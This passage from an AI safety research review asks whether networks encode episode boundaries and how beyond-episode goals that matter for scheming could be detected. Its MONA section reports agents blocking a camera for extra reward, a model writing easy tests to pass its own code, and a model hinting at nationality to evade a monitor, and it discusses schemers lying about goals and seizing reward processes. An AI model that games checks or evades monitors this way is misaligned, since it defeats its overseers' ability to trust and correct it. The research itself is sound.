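Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, examined a task closer to the coin agent's. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to navigate to a goal in grids of up to 15 by 15 squares, choosing one move at a time. They trained probes to predict the next ten moves from the model's activations, taken either just before it began to reason or just after it finished.

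The best probe of activations after reasoning predicted the first move correctly 66.49 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent before reasoning and 25 percent by guessing. For longer plans, a prediction counted as correct only if every move up to that point was right. The best result was 7.3 percent for five moves, from activations before reasoning, and 3.8 percent for seven moves.

Part of this fall comes from the scoring. A probe that was right about each move 41.5 percent of the time, independently, would get five in a row right only 1.2 percent of the time. The observed rate of 7.3 percent is much higher, perhaps because routes often continue in a straight line. The numbers therefore don't show that the model's plan ends after a few moves. The plan's apparent length also depends on when researchers probe the activations, which held more information about the long route before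 reasoning and more about the next step afterwards.

Another probe estimated the length of the whole route, and its estimates were close but usually not exact. Route length in this task depends largely on the distance to the goal, so the estimate could come from the model's rough map of the grid instead of a count of the steps left. Arghal and colleagues also stopped any run that exceeded one and a half times the length of the shortest route, but they probed for the map, the moves and the route length, not for that limit.

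Attempts to change the model's behaviour mostly failed. Replacing activations in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect on the model's moves. Replacing them in every layer at once changed the moves, but only when done at the tokens describing the grid or the token just before the move. The model may spread the information over many layers, so that changing one is not enough, or it may not use the information at the positions where the probes worked.

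### How much of a response is left

In the usual reinforcement learning setup for language models, an episode is one response, so an estimate of the tokens remaining roughly tracks how much of the episode is left. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to predict the number of tokens remaining. They compared the probes with always guessing the median, and with a simpler method that estimates the length once, at the end of the prompt, and then subtracts one for every token. The table gives the average error, in tokens, on school mathematics problems.

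| Model | Median guess | Countdown from the prompt | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 124.3 | 94.5 | 76.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7 | 82.9 | 66.9 |

The probe beat the median guess in all 20 tested combinations of model and dataset, and beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of them. The activations therefore often contain an estimate that improves as the model writes. Some of this information is only about the kind of question. On Llama's mathematics answers, a predictor that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved about half the improvement that the probe did at the end of the prompt.

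The probe's estimate also jumped by an average of 73 tokens when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that the model was about to reconsider and so write more. At comparable tokens, the estimate fell by 0.7. But the probe may just have learned that the word "Wait" comes before more text.

Merzouk and colleagues then steered Llama by adding the probe's direction to its activations. Answers averaged 227 tokens without steering and between 155 and 283 with it. The researchers chose the layer after seeing the results and did not check whether a random direction would have a similar effect. Even with that check, steering would show only that the direction can control length, and they leave open whether the model uses it without steering.

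Other researchers have found signs of length in different places. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) also used probes to look for a response's length before the model starts writing. *LARFT* (2026) tests separately for a planned length at the first token and a running count at the last. The count was readable from the second layer onwards. It shows how much the model has written, but indicates how much remains only if the network also has some estimate of the total.

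DiffusionGemma's estimate of its response length can be read without a probe. The model works on all the positions in a response together and revises them over several passes. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a request for two sentences on photosynthesis. After the first pass, the model gave a probability close to 1 that each position beyond the 55th would be empty, although its word predictions were still uncertain. The final response had 50 tokens.

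All of these experiments concern endings that the model produces itself. Merzouk and colleagues excluded every response that reached their limit of 1,024 tokens, because those responses have no natural end to predict. On one set of long reasoning problems, this removed between 31 and 37.5 percent of Llama's responses. The excluded responses are the relevant ones for studying episode boundaries, because the software decides where they end. A closer test would take the maximum length used in a model's own reinforcement learning and check whether its activations change as a response approaches that limit.

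### Features that only look like a boundary

Networks trained by reinforcement learning from the start are often smaller and easier to examine. The agents that Deverett and colleagues trained on a timing task had an internal counter, but it measured an interval within the task rather than the time until the episode ended.

*DRLViz* (2019) presents a tool for viewing a game-playing agent's memory. An expert using the tool noticed a number in the memory that had one value at the start of an episode, switched when a piece of green armour came into view, and kept the new value until the end. In another episode, where the armour was visible from the start, the number had its second value throughout. The expert concluded that it recorded whether the agent had seen or collected armour. Someone who saw only the first episode could have mistaken the switch for a division of the episode into two phases.

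A feature that changes near the end of an episode could be tracking a nearly empty maze, a long response or a solved problem. To connect the change to training, researchers would have to move the point where credit stops, keep everything else the same, and see whether the change moves too. Wu and colleagues changed how far credit travels between tokens, but they compared losses and did not look for a boundary in the activations.

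*Internal Planning in Language Models* came somewhat closer by training some models to predict several upcoming tokens from each position instead of one. With the grammar, where models predicted four, information about later tokens faded slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens, but the paper found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training across the tasks. Both experiments changed which later tokens could shape the computation at an earlier one, but neither moved the end of the training sequence.

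## Can goals that reach past the episode be found without an internal boundary?

Reading a goal from a network's activations doesn't show whether the goal reaches past the episode, because that also depends on the episode's length, which is a fact about training. A detector that reads only the network therefore can't classify every goal correctly, though it may do well on goals that are far enough in the future.

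### One network with two training histories

Suppose two teams train the coin agent with the simplest policy gradient method, using the same starting weights and the same random numbers. Both simulators run for 20 minutes, and the coins disappear after ten minutes in both. The only difference is that the first team's software stops adding rewards to the return after 600 moves, and the second team's after 1,200.

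The second team's returns include 600 extra rewards, all zero, so the first 600 moves have the same returns in both histories. The later moves have a return of zero and add nothing to the update. Every update is therefore the same for both teams, and they finish with identical networks.

Suppose both networks have learned to care about coins up to the 15th minute. This is a beyond-episode goal for the first team, whose software would have ignored a coin in the 15th minute, but not for the second team, whose software would have counted it. A probe gets the same activations from both networks, so it gives the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong for one of them.

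Someone could object that no coin ever appeared after the tenth minute, so the second team's updates weren't sensitive to anything there. Carlsmith defines the incentivized episode by what the updates are causally sensitive to, which allows this reading, and he admits that the concept is hard to measure and define. If only actual consequences count, the second team needs some coins that appear after the tenth minute, and the two networks would probably differ. But the definition still allows two such histories to end at the same weights.

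In *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming*, Carlsmith wants researchers to establish the size of the episode first. He thinks it will otherwise be difficult to usefully debate whether a model has beyond-episode goals.

### Comparing a date with the training records

Researchers could leave the episode out of the search. They would describe a goal by the outcome it concerns and when that outcome would occur, then compare that date with an episode boundary computed from the training records.

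This works well for distant goals. A goal about the world in 30 years reaches 60 times as far as a six-month training run, so an estimate of its date could be wrong by a factor of ten and still show that the goal reaches past the run. Carlsmith makes the same point with month-long episodes and a goal about distant galaxies in the year five trillion. No training process on Earth can directly penalize a model for ignoring what happens in that year.

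It is harder to tell whether a goal about tomorrow reaches past the episode, because episodes vary in length. Cursor's users mostly react to an edit within an hour, whereas some coding agents work on one task for more than a day. The records may also contain no single episode length, since a language model's own output can end its episode. Yang and colleagues describe a method called ThinkPrune that gives no reward to responses over a token limit and lowers the limit from one round of training to the next. Such a run has episodes of many lengths, so whether a goal that falls between the shortest and the longest reaches past the episode depends on which length the researcher picks.

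Researchers also need a way to read the goal. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, where they found 122 attention heads in a 32-billion-parameter coding model that carry the next step of a task. They added the heads' output to a second run of the same model and asked it to describe that step. When they took the output three tokens before the model began writing the step's code, the description was at least partly right more than 90 percent of the time. When they moved the same activations from a Python program to a C++ one, the model usually carried out the same operation in C++.

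Sen Sharma and colleagues mainly test coding steps that the prompt spells out, such as checking a list for palindromes, and they don't extract dates. Goals can also affect the output through routes other than the heads they studied. Performance stayed largely intact when they blocked 122 heads from seeing the task, and fell sharply only when they blocked 250. They propose that the model keeps rereading the task and comparing it with the progress so far, rather than carrying a goal forward. If so, an aim that covers a year of work might appear in the activations only as the next step. The time spans that Gupta and Shenk decoded don't show how far the model's own goals reach, since they belong to the situation in the prompt.

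Another option is to ask the model about its goals. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a model carries out a hidden objective and then answers questions about it. Some tests also include an innocent decoy objective that the model can cite instead. But the hidden objective is written in the model's context, so the model can reread it. A goal that came from training may not be written anywhere the model can read, and a schemer would have reason to lie about it.

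Some goals also don't specify a time. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests that an AI might want strong reinforcement for each action, or might want developers to deploy it regardless of its reward. Deployment after training falls outside every training episode, whenever it happens. For a goal like "solve this problem", researchers would have to find how late a solution could come and still affect what the model does now.

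### Offering coins on either side of the boundary

If researchers know where the return stops, they can test whether an agent's choices change there. Suppose the coin agent can take one coin now or two coins five minutes later. In a ten-minute episode, an agent that chooses to wait in the second minute would get the two coins in the seventh, but one that chooses to wait in the seventh would get them in the twelfth, after the return has stopped.

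The delay is the same in both cases, so an agent with a constant discount rate makes the same choice each time. An agent that cares only about the first ten minutes waits in the first case and takes the single coin in the second, if it can keep track of time. An agent that waits in both cases is giving up reward for something that training never counted. We can learn this from its choices, without finding a boundary in its activations.

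Carlsmith proposes training models on episodes of different lengths, before they understand that they are in training, and testing how far ahead their goals extend. In the coin maze, researchers could lengthen the episode to 20 minutes and check whether the point at which the agent's choices change moves too.

Success at longer tasks isn't enough to show that an agent cares about longer-term outcomes. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes policies that train only on nearby goals and become better at reaching distant ones. An agent that learned to cross one room may be able to cross ten without caring about anything new.

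The recent tests on language models use fictional offers of money. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) gave Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. Some prompts added a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller sum could meet. The model still picked the larger sum 47 to 53 percent of the time. Its choice depended mostly on the position of the options, and the size of the reward made almost no difference.

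A researcher who saw only these choices might conclude that the model cares about outcomes past the deadline, when it failed to apply the deadline. Several frontier models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made choices consistent with the deadline 95 to 100 percent of the time, but some of the smaller Claude models seemed to use a simple rule that stopped working at longer horizons.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues also changed Qwen's preference by steering, which at the best setting raised the odds of a long-term answer over a short-term one by a factor of about 3.4. This shows that something in the network can shift its choices between sooner and later rewards. But the rewards were sums of money for someone in a prompt, and neither option arrived after the end of the model's own training episode. The same is true of the question set in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables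 Better Steering* (2026), where a model writes A or B to choose between a smaller reward now and a larger one later.

Small simulated worlds allow cleaner tests because the agent can experience the rewards and researchers control the run lengths. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses grid-world agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. A fully neutral agent would bring about each available length equally often and still do well in whichever length it got, and the trained agents came close to this. Training can therefore shape how an agent treats the end of a run, and researchers can see the effect in the agent's choices. However, these tests concern the length of a run rather than rewards after it.

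Choice tests still work least well on the most worrying models, those that understand training well enough to turn down the later coins on purpose.

### Planting a longer goal

A third approach is to build agents whose goals researchers already know and test a detector on them. But planting a goal that reaches beyond the episode is difficult. If researchers reward the coin agent for leaving coins where it will find them in the next run, the return has to cover both runs. The incentivized episode then includes both runs, so the goal no longer reaches beyond it.

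Researchers can avoid this by recording an agent that leaves coins for later and training a second agent to imitate its moves. The loss depends only on whether the moves match the recording, so what the second agent collects later doesn't affect any update.

Researchers could then give some agents ten-minute returns and others twenty-minute returns, and plant the fifteen-minute goal in half of each group. A detector that picks out every agent with the planted goal is detecting how far the goal reaches, and the training records can supply the return's length for comparison. If it picks out only the planted agents with ten-minute returns, it must also be using some trace of the return's length inside the network. The two identical coin networks show that such a trace need not exist.

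Experiments that planted other behaviours in language models suggest that the results of this kind of test can depend on how the behaviour was trained. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The success of four interpretability methods still varied greatly with how the quirk was trained. Quirks were often harder to find when their training data was part of a model's ordinary later training, and generally much harder when the model had learned them by imitating another model.

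A detector that finds a planted fifteen-minute goal might therefore be responding to how the goal was planted. Imitation solves the problem with the return, but it could also make the goal unusually hard to detect. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a planted model is a valid test only if it shows the behaviour reliably and stays about as capable as the model it stands in for. A coin agent can meet the first condition, but it is a poor stand-in for a model that could scheme.

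### A door that ends the episode

Designers can also make the boundary easier to specify from outside. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an idealized agent, BoMAI, that runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator in the room reads its messages, replies and gives it rewards. If the operator presses a button to leave, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps get a reward of zero.

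BoMAI chooses actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. It can't affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then those rewards are fixed. Power over the outside world is therefore no use to it, even if it knows how to get that power.

Cohen and colleagues point out that this argument isn't enough, because the agent acts on its own model of the world. It might predict that its reward is whatever number a certain memory cell contains, and that the operator could later start a process that changes the cell. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this model fits all the agent's experience as well as the correct one.

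Their answer is to favour models that need little memory to predict what happens within an episode. A model's starting probability is proportional to

β^ℓ

where ℓ is the number of memory cells it can use during the episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. With β at 0.1, needing two more cells makes a model a hundred times less likely at the start. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode should need extra cells, so it should lose to one that treats that world as frozen until the door opens.

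Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. The proof assumes that BoMAI considers the true model and that accurate but harmful models need more memory than the true one. BoMAI is also far too demanding to run. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) uses the same sealed room, and its safety argument again relies on an assumption.

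The idealized algorithm contains a boundary because its designers wrote one into the sum it maximizes. Training a neural network in the same room wouldn't build that sum into it. The network's rewards would stop when the door opened, but it could still learn the goal of getting coins over all time, just as the ordinary coin agent could.

### Approval in place of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, shorten the episode to a single step. To keep the agent useful, an overseer judges how much each action is likely to help later, and this judgment becomes part of the immediate reward:

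r = rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the ordinary reward for the step and rᴬ is the overseer's approval. The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action.

In one experiment, an agent in a small grid earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every step. The episode ends when a camera detects a box in the hole, so an agent that first blocks the camera can push in two boxes and earn nearly 2. Ordinary training credits the blocking move with those later rewards, while MONA credits it only with its own 0.01 penalty and the overseer's approval, which the overseer has no reason to give. When Farquhar and colleagues lengthened the optimization horizon, agents became more likely to block the camera.

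The same pattern appeared with language models. In a coding task, the model wrote tests and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its programs scored well on its own tests and badly on better ones. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its programs were better. In a loan task, a monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. The model with ordinary training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, but the model trained with MONA did not.

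The separation is easy to break. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on how a fixed copy of the model would finish the loan task, the hints returned. Approval then depended on outcomes, so later consequences again affected the update.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained with MONA has an incentive to control its current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can still gain by misleading the overseer now. They also say that MONA removes the training incentive for multi-step cheating but doesn't guarantee that the policy won't cheat, since a model might pursue such plans for reasons from elsewhere in its training.

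When an episode is only one step long, a beyond-episode goal is also weak evidence of a problem. The overseer approves of actions for their expected later benefits, so a good MONA agent may come to care about those benefits, as in Carlsmith's example of a company that rewards actions likely to bring long-term profit. Almost any useful goal would then reach past the episode, including the goals the designers wanted.

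### How much does the missing boundary matter?

One view is that the missing boundary is a minor problem of wording. This is right for distant goals, provided that researchers can tell how far ahead a goal reaches at all. People worry that schemers might seek power after training, and researchers can search for goals about that period without using the word "episode". If a model plans for the next 30 years, nobody needs to know whether its episodes lasted ten minutes or ten hours.

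The difficulty is more serious for a detector that has to classify goals near the boundary. If a model's goal covers the next 24 hours and estimates of its episode's length range from 12 to 36 hours, even a perfect reading of the goal won't show whether it reaches past the episode. The same uncertainty will make some of the detector's training labels wrong. With continual training and a smooth discount, there is no sharp boundary for better records to reveal.

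Those borderline labels may matter less for safety than they seem to. Carlsmith notes that a model trained on month-long episodes could have reason to help seize control of its reward process if doing so increased its reward within the month. That goal stays inside the episode, so even a perfect detector of beyond-episode goals would miss it.
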